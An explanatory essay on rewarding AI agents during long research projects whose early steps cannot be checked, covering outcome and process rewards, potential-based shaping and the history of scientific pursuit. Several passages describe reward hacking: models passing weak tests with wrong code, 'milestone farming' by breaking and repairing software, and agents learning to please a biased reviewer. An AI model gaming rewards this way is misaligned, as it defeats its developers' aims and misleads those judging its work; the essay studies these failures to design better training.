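# Rewarding AI for long research projects whose early steps cannot be checked

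## What makes early research impossible to check?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting the system so that the choices in high-scoring attempts become more likely. Developers of large language models use it widely, and it works best where a program can check the result, such as the answer to a sum or a piece of software that must pass tests. Research that runs for weeks or months can't be checked this way until late, if at all. In such research, an agent (an AI system that acts over many steps, usually with tools) pursues a stated goal through research directions, which are lines of work it can take up, continue or drop. The agent has to choose a direction long before anyone knows whether that direction leads anywhere, and its developers have to decide what to reward in the meantime.

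### How training by reward works

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing its next action from what it has seen so far. An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) sets out the standard formal model, in which at each step the agent acts, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected *return*, which is the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … over the episode, where γ is a discount between 0 and 1. A reward in month six counts as much as a reward today if γ is 1, and less if γ is below 1.

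The timing of rewards matters a great deal in long projects. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result. *AdaStep* (2026), which proposes a training method for agents, uses the simplest form, in which the last step earns 1 if the task succeeded and 0 otherwise, and every earlier step earns 0. A *process reward* goes to intermediate steps. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) surveys several ways to produce one and takes them as support for the view that outcome reward alone is too coarse for long tasks.

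A single final reward is coarse because it doesn't show which earlier decisions deserve the credit or blame for the result. Working this out is called *credit assignment*. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), which collects figures from 69 papers, reports that the language model DeepSeek-R1 writes about 23,000 tokens (word fragments) on an average problem from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. A single right-or-wrong signal has to cover all of them. In one software-engineering set-up, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. Some widely used algorithms spread the final reward evenly over the episode, so one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of sound actions after it. In a research project of several months, one signal would have to cover many more actions.

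Mathematics and coding have done well under this regime because they allow *verifiable rewards*, where a deterministic program checks the output and returns a positive number or 0. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the term to two 2024 papers, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, these programs are appealing because they give the same score every time, need almost no resources to run, and let engineers see exactly what they are rewarding. Where no program can check the output, developers train a second model on human preferences and use it to assign the score. The second model only approximates what people want, so the model being trained can exploit its errors. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats its purpose. Exact checkers reduce reward hacking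 but don't eliminate it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a model can exploit weak test cases and produce incorrect code that passes.

All of this needs a task that a program can verify, and some kinds of research meet that condition better than others. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares how long researchers in different fields wait to learn that they are wrong. A proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs, confirms a result or returns an error trace within seconds. In materials science, a quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and yields only a proxy for a compound's stability. Trying to make the compound can take months, and someone must then interpret the result.

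The record of automated research divides along the same line. Its clearest successes, according to Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, pair a generator of ideas with an automatic verifier; FunSearch, for example, keeps only programs that an evaluator can run and score. Elsewhere there is less to inspect. Of 24 runnable research systems that Ding and colleagues coded, 83% came with released code, but only 38% with any stated method for checking that a result was new. (Their coders agreed less often on the second figure than on the first.)

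Those gaps concern finished claims, but early research has a further difficulty that would remain even if a perfect checker could tell whether each claim was true as soon as an agent made it.

### Correctness, relevance and promise

A check on an early step could establish that the step is correct, for example that the proof is valid, the code runs or the measurement is accurate. It could establish that the step is relevant, meaning that it helps to reach the stated goal, or that the work the step makes possible is worth the resources it would take. That last judgement depends on *promise*, the chance that pursuing a direction with a given budget leads to the goal.

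Suppose an agent sets out to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. In its first week it proves a lemma that in every such pair after 3 and 5, the number between the primes is a multiple of 6. One of any three consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 3, and neither prime is, so the middle number must be. The middle number is also even, because both primes are odd. A proof assistant would confirm this in seconds, and a reader skimming the week's report might count the lemma as a step forward because it is about twin primes. But the lemma only restricts where a pair can occur. It would still be true if there were only a thousand pairs, and the agent needs to show that there are infinitely many.

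A relevant step may also leave the goal as hard to reach as before. Suppose an agent is trying to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes. A conjecture by Hardy and Littlewood gives a formula for roughly how many twin primes lie below any given number. The formula grows without limit, so any proof of it would also prove the original statement. An agent that derives this implication has taken a correct and plainly relevant step, but its chance of proving the formula within its budget is no higher than the chance it started with of proving the original statement. It may have spent a month on the derivation and be no closer to its goal.

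Judging a step's correctness, relevance and promise requires different evidence. A reviewer can often judge correctness from the step alone. Relevance depends on the later steps that would connect it to the goal, and in the first month most of those have not been written. Promise depends on every way the work could continue, on the budget, and on who is doing it, so a direction may be promising for a team with a year but not for an agent with a week. Even the project's outcome does not show whether a direction was promising, because a promising direction may succeed in only one of ten attempts.

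### Accepting an idea and pursuing it

Philosophers of science have a version of this problem. Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it, and *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) builds on his distinction. Accepting a theory means treating it as true, which requires evidence. Pursuing it means spending effort on it, which Peter Achinstein describes as formulating the theory precisely, relating it to other hypotheses, and drawing out and testing its consequences, without any commitment to its being true or even probable.

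A theory can be worth pursuing even if it isn't true. Physicists know that the Ising model, a drastically simplified picture of a magnet, is false as a description, but they have good reason to study it. An analogy or a rule of thumb can justify spending a month on a theory, even though it is a poor reason to believe the theory. A field can also sensibly pursue two contradictory theories, although a scientist cannot consistently accept both.

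If evidence of truth does not decide what to pursue, something else has to. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce treated the matter as economics: hypotheses are plentiful, testing them is expensive, and scientists should invest accordingly. Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, turn this into a small decision model. Pursuit of a hypothesis ends with scientists accepting it, rejecting it or remaining undecided. Each ending has some value for knowledge and some cost in time, labour and money. They subtract the expected cost from the expected value, which comes to:

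pursuit-worthiness = Σ Pr(ending | pursuit) × (value of ending − cost of ending)

with the sum running over the three endings. A rejection can have positive value, so it can be rational to pursue an idea that is probably false, for instance because it is cheap to rule out or because the attempt will improve a technique. Duerr and Fischer give an extreme case in the search for the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider, which physicists expected to be highly informative whether they found the particle or excluded it.

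The values in the formula also depend on whose goals are considered. Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer argue in *The rationality of scientific reasoning in the context of pursuit* that it is rational for someone to pursue something if and only if doing so is conducive to a set of goals. For an agent with one stated goal, a theory that specialists would love is valuable only to the extent that it raises the chance of reaching that goal.

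The formula has no source for its probabilities. Duerr and Fischer leave the weighing to competent scientists and concede that it typically does not reduce to a calculation. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues likewise assume that the weighing takes informed judgement in practice, and they warn of "illusions of pursuitworthiness", in which scientists overrate ideas because deep-learning tools make them quick and easy to pursue. The philosophical work therefore defines the target clearly but provides nothing that could do the job of the proof assistant.

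### Copernicus, Neptune and Vulcan

In 1543 Copernicus published a system in which the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun. Ptolemy's system, then about fourteen centuries old, had the Earth at the centre. An obvious way to score the new system would be to compare its predicted planetary positions with the sky. Gingerich (1975) did almost this in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*. Using modern calculations of where the planets stood in the sixteenth century, he graphed the errors in Johannes Stoeffler's tables, which were based on Ptolemy's theory, and in those of Johannes Stadius, who adopted Copernican parameters. The errors were about the same size. For Mars, the older tables were sometimes wrong by 5°, and Copernican tables were still wrong by nearly 5° in 1625.

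Other evidence from the period is just as mixed. Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* quotes the astronomer Tycho Brahe's recollection that a conjunction of Jupiter and Saturn in 1563 matched neither theory but came closer to the Copernican one. But Gingerich found entries in Tycho's observation books where the older tables did better. Counterbalance's *Two Mythological Arguments* explains that the two systems are so nearly equivalent geometrically that moving the centre to the Sun does not by itself improve the predictions. A preference for simplicity would not have helped either, since Gingerich counts 18 circles in Copernicus and 15 in Ptolemy for the motions of the Sun, Moon and planets in longitude.

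Copernicus did offer a more tightly connected system. Astronomers using Ptolemy's system could scale each planet's orbit independently, whereas in Copernicus's system the relative sizes of the orbits followed from the theory. Scholars still disagree about whether that was a good enough reason to adopt it at the time. Crupi (2023), in *The case of early Copernicanism*, reports that much of the literature holds that the early Copernicans were right by luck, since Earth-centred systems could account for the same known facts. Crupi disagrees and defends their choice on the grounds that a fact strongly confirms a theory when it follows from the theory together with another, independent fact, but not from the theory alone.

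Decisive observations came slowly. In 1610 Galileo saw that Venus shows a full set of phases, which ruled out Ptolemy's arrangement but not Tycho's, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth. Astronomers first measured stellar parallax, the small shift in a star's position that the Earth's motion produces, in 1838. Gingerich, in *Copernicus and the Aesthetic Impulse*, has some sympathy for contemporaries who withheld judgement until the evidence arrived. A reward for predictive accuracy would have scored the old and new systems equally. Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it allows that an astronomer in 1560 had sound reasons not to accept the new system and may still have had sound reasons to work on it.

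The discovery of Neptune looks like a success for early judgement. Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted, and *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence* (Lahav and Massimi, 2014) describes two responses. Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel suggested in the 1820s that the law of gravity might need changing, but this idea failed experimental tests. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the law and independently calculated where an unseen planet would have to be. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle found Neptune from Berlin, within 1° of Le Verrier's position and 10° of Adams's, according to *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (2024).

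Mercury's orbit also departed from Newton's theory. Its closest point to the Sun was advancing by 43 arcseconds per century (about a hundredth of a degree) more than the theory allowed. Le Verrier at first doubted that another planet so near the Sun could have gone unnoticed, but he changed his mind when an amateur astronomer reported a disk crossing the Sun's face, according to Science News' *Trust in gravity isn't always the best astronomy policy*. He named the planet Vulcan and calculated when and where it should appear, but it did not appear. Other observers still reported seeing it, and *Theoretical terms of contemporary cosmology as intellectual artifacts* (2017) stresses that Vulcan had been "observed" before astronomers dismissed it as an artefact. Eclipse photographs up to 1908 showed no such planet, and in 1915 Einstein's general relativity accounted for the 43 arcseconds without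 one.

Le Verrier's predictions of Neptune in 1846 and Vulcan in 1859 are a more awkward case than Copernicus for anyone who hopes to score research early. He applied the same theory and method to the same kind of anomaly both times, and by 1859 he had a famous success behind him. A reviewer grading the reasoning would have had good grounds to score the second prediction higher. The first succeeded and the second failed because Neptune existed and Vulcan did not. The philosopher Imre Lakatos distinguished progressive research programmes, whose new predictions come true, from degenerating ones, whose predictions fail, but that distinction helps only after the predictions have been tested against observations.

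Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews scientists and AI researchers, concludes from these episodes that it is almost impossible to tell in advance which programmes will prove productive, and that developers therefore cannot easily train AI on big conceptual breakthroughs. He also describes Copernicus's system as less accurate than Ptolemy's, but Gingerich's measurements suggest the two were about equally accurate. Patel's conclusion is probably too strong for research in general. These are famous cases about the deepest theories of their day, and most projects have much smaller aims. Galle needed only one night to find Neptune once he had a position to search. The cases do show that a programme can be soundly reasoned and fit existing data well without it being clear whether it will succeed, and that the wait for a decisive observation can last from one night to three centuries.

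### Two ways to fail

Le Verrier's Vulcan hypothesis was wrong, but it implied dates and positions that astronomers could check, and their failure to find the planet removed one explanation of Mercury's orbit. This is an informative failure because it leaves the next attempt better placed. *Unproductive abstraction* consists of general concepts or formalism that look like progress but do not raise the chance of reaching the goal. In the decision model above, an informative failure ends in a rejection that has some value, while unproductive abstraction tends to leave everyone undecided after months of work.

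A testable hypothesis can become untestable if it is revised after each failure. When predicted crossings of the Sun failed to occur, Le Verrier adjusted Vulcan's orbit and announced new dates. After enough such adjustments, a failed prediction no longer rules much out. Abstraction alone doesn't make a theory impossible to check. General relativity is about as abstract as physics gets, and it gave the correct value for the anomalous precession of Mercury's orbit.

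Informative failures are worth keeping because models can learn from them. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Raccuglia and colleagues, who trained a machine-learning model on unpublished failed attempts to synthesise compounds. The model was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new vanadium selenites. Journals seldom publish such attempts, so a language model trained on the published literature learns mostly about the directions that worked and very little about how researchers decided to abandon the rest.

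### An invented example

The following case and its numbers are invented. An agent has six months to build a method that detects when a language model asserts something it internally represents as false. The agent succeeds if the method passes a final test on models the agent has never seen.

In direction A, the agent trains simple detectors on a model's internal activity, finds out where they break and tries again. After a month it has three detectors that failed, one that does slightly better than chance, and a page of untidy notes. Direction B is a polished general theory of sincerity in neural networks, with careful definitions, a taxonomy and four valid theorems. Suppose A reaches the goal in 10% of attempts and B in 1%, but a reviewer who reads both reports at the end of the first month prefers B 70% of the time.

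Even a careful reviewer could prefer B, because its theorems are correct, its vocabulary matches the goal, and most of A's results so far are failures. If a laboratory continues whichever direction the reviewer prefers, its chance of success is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.7%. Tossing a coin would give 5.5%, and always choosing A would give 10%. An agent that learned to maximise this reviewer's approval would choose B every time and succeed in 1% of projects, because training reinforces whatever errors reviewers fail to catch.

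The laboratory does not know that one direction has a 10% chance of success and the other 1%. If it ran each direction once to the end, there would be an 89% chance (0.90 × 0.99) that both would fail, and it would then still have almost no idea which had been the better choice.

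## What happens if only the final result is rewarded?

The laboratory in the invented example could ignore the monthly reports and reward the agent only when its method passes the final test. Direction B, the polished theory of sincerity, would earn nothing unless it produced a working detector. The reviewer's bias towards B would no longer matter, but the laboratory would have to train its agent on a single reward per project, which would nearly always be zero.

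### One number for thousands of decisions

Developers mostly train language models with *policy gradient* methods, which make the following update after an attempt:

change in the model ∝ A × Σ ∇ log π(action | what the agent had seen)

The sum runs over all the actions in the episode. ∇ log π is the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters to make an action more likely. A is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the attempt did than a baseline. GRPO, a common method of this type, runs a group of attempts at the same task and uses their average reward as the baseline. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage.

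Suppose one attempt in a group of eight succeeds. The average reward is 1/8, so every action in the successful attempt gets an advantage of 7/8, and every action in the other seven gets −1/8. (GRPO also rescales these numbers, which doesn't affect the point.) If the agent in the successful attempt spent a week on a theory it never used, training makes that kind of theorising more likely too. Over many groups this mistake averages out, because a harmless digression appears as often in failures as in successes. A digression that uses up time the agent needed appears more often in failures, so training discourages it.

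The main attraction of outcome reward is that it can train the agent to choose the better direction even when nobody at the laboratory knows which one that is. Suppose the agent starts with the reviewer's preferences and picks B in 70% of projects. In 1,000 projects, it picks A 300 times and succeeds about 30 times, and it picks B 700 times and succeeds about 7 times. Direction A accounts for about 30 of the 37 successes, so training moves the agent towards A. The three broken detectors from A's first month do not reduce its reward.

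The argument assumes the final test is sound. If the false statements in the test are longer than the true ones, a detector that measures length will pass, and training will reinforce whatever led the agent to build it.

### Why the signal is weak

The other 963 projects earn nothing. At this success rate, about 74% of groups of eight contain no success. Every advantage in such a group is zero, so the model doesn't change. *What Broke & Why* describes an extreme case in which the chosen task was far beyond the model's ability. The reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 training steps. The software worked correctly, but the model never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from.

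Long projects make this worse because each additional step that has to go right makes success rarer. Fu and colleagues analyse a task with n sub-goals, where the agent reaches each one with probability p if it has reached all the previous ones. When only the final result is rewarded, the signal-to-noise ratio of the update shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2), so the number of attempts needed for an equally clear update grows as 1/pⁿ. If p is 0.8, an agent gets through 10 sub-goals in about 11% of attempts, 20 in about 1%, and 50 in roughly one attempt in 70,000. In one of their simulated tasks, a single success took over 12 million attempts.

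Even a completed project provides little information to learn from. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* contrasts reinforcement learning with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token and gets feedback on every token. In reinforcement learning, the model may produce thousands or even millions of tokens before it gets a single bit of feedback. A bit is the information in a fair coin toss, and a result that everyone expected contains less. By the standard formula, the result of one project provides an average of 0.47 bits in direction A and 0.08 bits in direction B.

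Some experimental evidence supports this picture. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that training only a small set of added parameters with reinforcement learning works as well as training the whole model. This result had been predicted from the small amount of information in the rewards. Reinforcement learning has nevertheless greatly improved language models, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) treats this success as a puzzle. Some people argue that the method only brings out behaviour the model could already produce. If they are right, outcome reward could strengthen an agent's existing judgement about research directions but not supply judgement it lacked.

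### What it takes to tell A from B

Suppose the laboratory wants to establish from final results alone that A is better than B. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and it wants an 80% chance of detecting the real one. The usual approximation for the number of runs in each direction is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0.99) / (0.10 − 0.01)² ≈ 97

So the laboratory needs about 100 complete runs of each, and would expect ten successes in A and one in B. The cost depends on how long a run lasts. The table assumes each run uses one AI chip throughout.

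| 100 runs of A and 100 of B | One-day projects | Six-month projects |
|---|---|---|
| Total agent time | 200 days | 100 years |
| Computing | 4,800 chip-hours | about 876,000 chip-hours |
| Calendar time, ten runs at once | 20 days | 10 years |
| Calendar time, all runs at once | 1 day | 6 months |

Training can push an agent towards A on evidence much too weak to be statistically significant. But the laboratory would have to compare many directions, not just two, and repeat the process for other goals. It could avoid most of this work by stopping hopeless runs early, but it would then need to judge which runs are promising, which is the ability it was hoping to train.

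Rewarding only the final result is already difficult for much shorter projects. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to reproduce published machine-learning papers. One full attempt can take more than 12 hours, which they considered too long for reinforcement learning on complete attempts. They instead cut attempts off at a time limit, raised the limit in stages, and had another model score the code against a list of criteria. The staged training added 6.67 points on PaperBench, a test of reproducing papers, and brought the agent to 62.59. However, the reward came from a model's judgement of partly finished work rather than from a final result. The agent also didn't have to choose a research direction, because the original researchers had already found one that worked.

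### Would long projects teach taste?

*Research taste* is skill at choosing problems, ideas and experiments before their results are known. One hope is that outcome reward on long projects would teach this skill indirectly, without anyone having to define it. An agent that trains on a list of simple lemmas only has to prove what is on the list, while one that trains on theorems requiring months of work has to decide which lemmas to prove. It can prove the theorem only if enough of those lemmas turn out to be useful, so rewarding the proof would also reward taste.

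This idea came up in a forum dispute around *A Bear Case*, a sceptical post about AI progress from early 2025. The sceptics replied that such training is tractable only if successful runs are already close to what the model usually does. Suppose a proof depends on ten choices of lemma and the agent gets each one right 10% of the time. It will finish one attempt in ten billion, so training never gets started. A commenter answered that models succeed surprisingly often when they are allowed thousands of attempts, and that a series of gradually harder problems might therefore take them a long way. (Another later thought that most of the post's forecasts looked wrong, though without much confidence.)

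*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tests a small version of this problem. A small language model was given a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph, with ten branches of ten nodes each, and asked for the path from the centre to the end of a particular branch. The model never found one. Training it on outcome reward alone brought no improvement, and neither did three methods designed for scarce rewards. Two of these methods estimate the value of an intermediate step by continuing from it several times and counting the successes. Since there were no successes, every step got a value of zero.

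They then mixed in an equal number of easier graphs with five branches of five nodes each, and the model learned to solve the original graphs with the same outcome reward. Other easy graphs didn't help. When the easy graphs had only two branches, the model often explored two branches of the hard graphs and then committed to an answer. When the branches were only two nodes long, it learned to look the answer up directly and showed no sign of backtracking. So the sceptics are right that training can't start from zero, but easier problems can get it started, as the commenter said, if they require the same kind of search as the hard ones.

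### Chaining short problems into long ones

In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) built long problems from short ones because developers have few long problems with known answers. They linked school-level word problems from a collection called GSM8K so that each answer fed into the next problem. In one chain, a babysitter's earnings determine the price of a wallet, and the money still needed to buy it determines the number of pages in a letter. The model, Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, earned a reward only if the last answer was correct. It trained on single problems first, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, with 200 training steps at each length.

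Accuracy on chains of five rose from 3.57% to 9.82%. With the same compute, training only on chains of five gave 1.49%, and training on a random mixture of lengths gave 0%. The model also improved on chains longer than any it had trained on, from 0% to 3.53% at length six. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, its score rose from 5.10% to 10.52%, compared with 6.88% after ordinary training on single problems. Transfer was uneven, with accuracy doubling on logic puzzles and falling slightly on geometry.

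The chains also show that long tasks require more than accuracy on each part. Before training, the model solved 82.79% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved about 69% of two-problem chains, but it solved 35%. Motwani and colleagues attribute the gap to the need for separate skills, such as keeping track of intermediate results. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found a similar pattern on data-structure tasks. Training on single operations barely helped with long sequences of them, but training on the sequences improved both.

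Motwani and colleagues also explain mathematically why the order matters. In their simplified model, an agent that starts on full-length chains needs exponentially more attempts per update as the chains get longer. If it masters each length before moving to the next, the number of attempts grows only in proportion to the length, because the agent already succeeds at everything except the newest step. This is a good answer to the objection that successful runs are too rare.

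It doesn't show that the agent would acquire taste, because the prompt lists the problems in order and every one is needed for the answer, so the model never has to decide what to work on. In the twin-prime example, the agent's difficulty was choosing among the many true lemmas it could prove, almost none of which would help. To teach that choice, developers would need a graded series of *projects*, perhaps lasting a day, then a week, then a month, with tempting dead ends at every stage that resemble the ones in longer projects. An agent that practises on projects with two plausible directions may learn to give up after trying two, as Prakash and Buvanesh's model did.

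The later stages would still be slow. If each update needs fresh attempts from the latest version of the model, 200 updates on six-month projects take a century, even if many attempts run in parallel. There may also be a limit to the length of project that outcome reward can teach. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that, for a simple language model, outcome reward teaches the model to combine steps up to a critical length, beyond which the gradient is close to zero. Nobody has shown where such a limit would fall for a research agent.

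### Repeating the attempt

GRPO compares several attempts at the same task from the same starting point. Some tasks can't be repeated this way, even though their results are easy to check. Dwarkesh Patel's essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* calls the missing property "grindability". A thousand agents can practise adding a feature to identical copies of a piece of software. It's also easy to check whether an Amazon order went through, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practising on its site. Patel thinks this is an underrated reason why AI systems had improved more slowly at operating websites and applications than at coding. Engineers can build copies of websites, but they can't rerun an election or a court case with one decision changed.

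Research is somewhere in between. A laboratory can restart a machine-learning project from a saved state as often as it can afford to, whereas a study that follows patients for two years happens once. Another difficulty, particular to research, is that once someone solves a problem, the solution may end up in the next model's training data, and a later "success" might only be recall.

AI companies are trying to avoid much of this by training on millions of short, checkable tasks and relying on the skills to carry over to long projects. Patel doubts that the skills will carry over as well as the companies hope. His evidence is a remark by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that models may do worse on texts longer than those they were trained on, and Patel admits that he may be reading too much into it. The results on chained word problems are some evidence that skills do carry over, but they come from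 only one small model and from tasks with known answers.

### Late answers and missing answers

Some work is hard to check only because its outcome isn't known yet. Anyone can grade a forecast of next year's chip prices once those prices are known, and a strategy memo becomes much easier to judge once its predictions have come true or failed. For tasks like these, a laboratory can store a complete record of what the agent did and assign the reward when the result arrives. The delay still causes a problem, because the laboratory will probably be training a different model by then. The update formula above applies to the model that took the actions, and correcting for the difference gets less reliable the more the two models differ.

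Other questions may never be settled. Experts can disagree about whether an AI safety plan is any good, or whether an explanation of what happens inside a neural network makes conceptual sense, and still disagree two years later. The detector project contains both types of question. The laboratory can find out in six months whether the method passes when tested on models the agent has never seen. But it can't find out whether the method would work on a future model that has learned to hide what it represents as false, because no such model is available to test. That question has no final result to reward, so any reward has to come from a substitute test or someone's judgement.

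## Can progress be scored step by step?

A laboratory that can't wait for final results could reward the agent for progress along the way. In the detector project, it might give a reward of 1 for a method that passes the final test and 0.1 each time the agent's software goes from failing its checks to passing them. The agent would get feedback in the first week instead of the sixth month. But it could also break the software and repair it to collect another 0.1, which is *milestone farming*. After eleven rounds, it would have collected more than the reward for passing the final test. The laboratory could stop the loop by rewarding each milestone only once, but the agent might still get more reward by collecting easy milestones than by attempting the hard part.

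### Paying for changes in a potential

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a way to reward progress without changing which behaviour is best. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ, a function that gives each state of the project a number, usually higher for states that seem closer to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an added reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

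If the discount γ is 1, the added reward is the change in potential, so the agent loses exactly as much by breaking the software as it gains by repairing it. If γ is below 1, going from s to s′ and back adds (γ² − 1)Φ(s) in total. This is never positive if Φ isn't negative, so the agent gains nothing by going in circles.

The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the added rewards come to

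[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum *telescopes* to its first and last terms. The agent can't affect Φ(s₀) because it doesn't choose where it starts. If the designer also sets the potential to 0 wherever an episode can end, the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Adding the same constant to every attempt can't change which policy has the highest expected return. The theorem guarantees this even for a badly chosen Φ, although a bad Φ can still slow learning.

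The guarantee depends on the potential assigned at the end of an attempt. Suppose an attempt reaches a potential of 0.6 and then fails the final test. If the final potential is set to 0, the last step subtracts 0.6, which cancels everything the agent earned for progress. If the designer leaves it at 0.6, the agent keeps that reward, and a policy that reliably reaches 0.6 may score higher than one that occasionally succeeds.

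Taking the reward back causes a problem for GRPO, because when all eight attempts in a group fail, their totals all equal −Φ(s₀) and the model again learns nothing from the group. An algorithm that learns from individual steps can still use the earlier feedback, but a laboratory that compares whole attempts has to give up either the guarantee or the extra signal.

### A graph of checkable states

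*TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) gives up the guarantee. It introduces 1,170 computer tasks in seven fields, from data engineering to quantum computing, each built backwards from its answer. A program first generates a complete and correct "latent world", such as a retailer's customers, products and sales. The program then writes this world out as files and damages them in ways it records, for instance by duplicating some entries and deleting others. The agent sees only the damaged files and has to produce a clean database. Because the program keeps a hidden copy of the undamaged version, it can check the agent's work against it at any stage.

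The potential comes from a graph of the stages of the work. Each checkable state v in the graph has a weight w_v, and the weights add up to 1. After every turn, a scorer compares the agent's files with the latent world and gives each state a score between 0 and 1. The credit c̃_v for a state is the lowest score among that state and everything it depends on, and the potential is

Φ(s) = Σ w_v c̃_v(s)

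Suppose the database layout has an invented weight of 0.2, the table of sales 0.5 and the summary totals 0.3. The layout is perfect, the sales table scores 0.6 and the totals match the hidden answer exactly. Because the totals depend on the sales table, their score is reduced to 0.6, and Φ is (0.2 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 0.6) = 0.68. This rule stops the agent from earning full credit for totals it guessed or copied.

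Hu and colleagues admit a task only if its potential Φ is anchored, monotone and independent. *Anchored* means that Φ is 0 for the untouched files and for 14 kinds of cheating, such as empty output or a copy of the input, and reaches 1 exactly when the strict final check passes. Otherwise, an agent could get credit for doing nothing or full marks for a wrong answer. *Monotone* means that Φ rises as the agent completes stages and falls when it destroys completed work. *Independent* means that the scorer shares no code with the final check or the reference solutions, so that a bug in one does not carry over to the others.

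The total reward for an attempt is 1 for passing plus 0.25 × Φ(s_T). A pass therefore earns 1.25 and a failure at most 0.25, so no failure can outscore a success. But a policy that passes less often can still earn a higher average reward. A policy that passes 5% of the time and otherwise comes very close earns about 0.30 per attempt, while one that passes 20% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing earns 0.25. Hu and colleagues show that this can happen only when the two success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points. They also report strict pass rates, which would expose a model that had learned to come close without finishing.

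The potential, Φ, supplies the missing signal. In 24 groups of eight attempts at a warehouse task, final-result reward gave 0 to all 192 attempts, including one that built a complete database but ran out of space before submitting it. Every group would have been useless for training. Under Φ, scores differed within every group.

Training produced small gains. Hu and colleagues tested their 27-billion-parameter model on 18 expert-written tasks from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. Training raised the share of attempts that fully solved a task from 12% to 16%, and the number of tasks solved at least once in five attempts from three to five. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 also solved five tasks, but much more reliably, succeeding in 28% of all attempts. To isolate the effect of the progress reward, Hu and colleagues trained a smaller model on the same tasks in two ways. With final-result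 reward alone, its average score stayed at 0.25. With the progress reward, it rose to 0.29, and each training step took about half as much computing. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small model and 18 tasks.

One variant rewarded the agent with Φ itself after every turn instead of the change in Φ. An agent could then be rewarded again for the same progress on every turn it stayed in a good state. Attempts got longer, and more of them ran out of space before the agent submitted anything. This looks like milestone farming, but this variant also stopped passing credit back to earlier turns, which could explain part of the result.

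### Rewarding the turns of a data analysis

*Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to work that is closer to research. The agent receives a dataset and a hypothesis, and must write and run code to reach a statistical conclusion. Each task has a hidden graph of the evidence that a sound analysis should produce, with steps such as inspecting the data, fitting a model, checking its assumptions and testing whether the result is robust. Ten experts from the relevant fields reviewed the types of steps, their order and the rules for accepting them.

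The potential is the fraction of steps completed. If a task has N required steps plus the final submission, the agent earns 1/(N + 1) the first time it completes each one. A turn earns nothing if it repeats earlier work, attempts a step before its prerequisites, or combines several analyses in one piece of code. The agent also earns nothing for submitting a conclusion before completing all the required steps. The training algorithm then compares each turn's reward with the average for the same turn number in other attempts at the task, so that credit goes to the turn that produced the evidence.

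On DataSciBench, a collection of data-science tasks, the original 14-billion-parameter model succeeded 32.4% of the time. Training on worked examples raised this to 46.8%. Adding GRPO after that raised it to 49.5%, while adding the turn-level reward instead raised it to 56.3%. The largest gains over GRPO were in exploring and modelling data, where intermediate decisions matter most. On a benchmark of business data analysis, however, the model reached only 17.8%, compared with 38.9% for a specialised model half its size. The skills it learned seem to be fairly specific to the kind of analysis it trained on.

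Under these rules, an analyst who saw that the data could not answer the question, or who found a sound shortcut, would get no credit for the steps in the graph that they skipped. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that accepted steps are only a proxy for scientific quality and do not show that the agent discovered anything new.

### Replicating a figure

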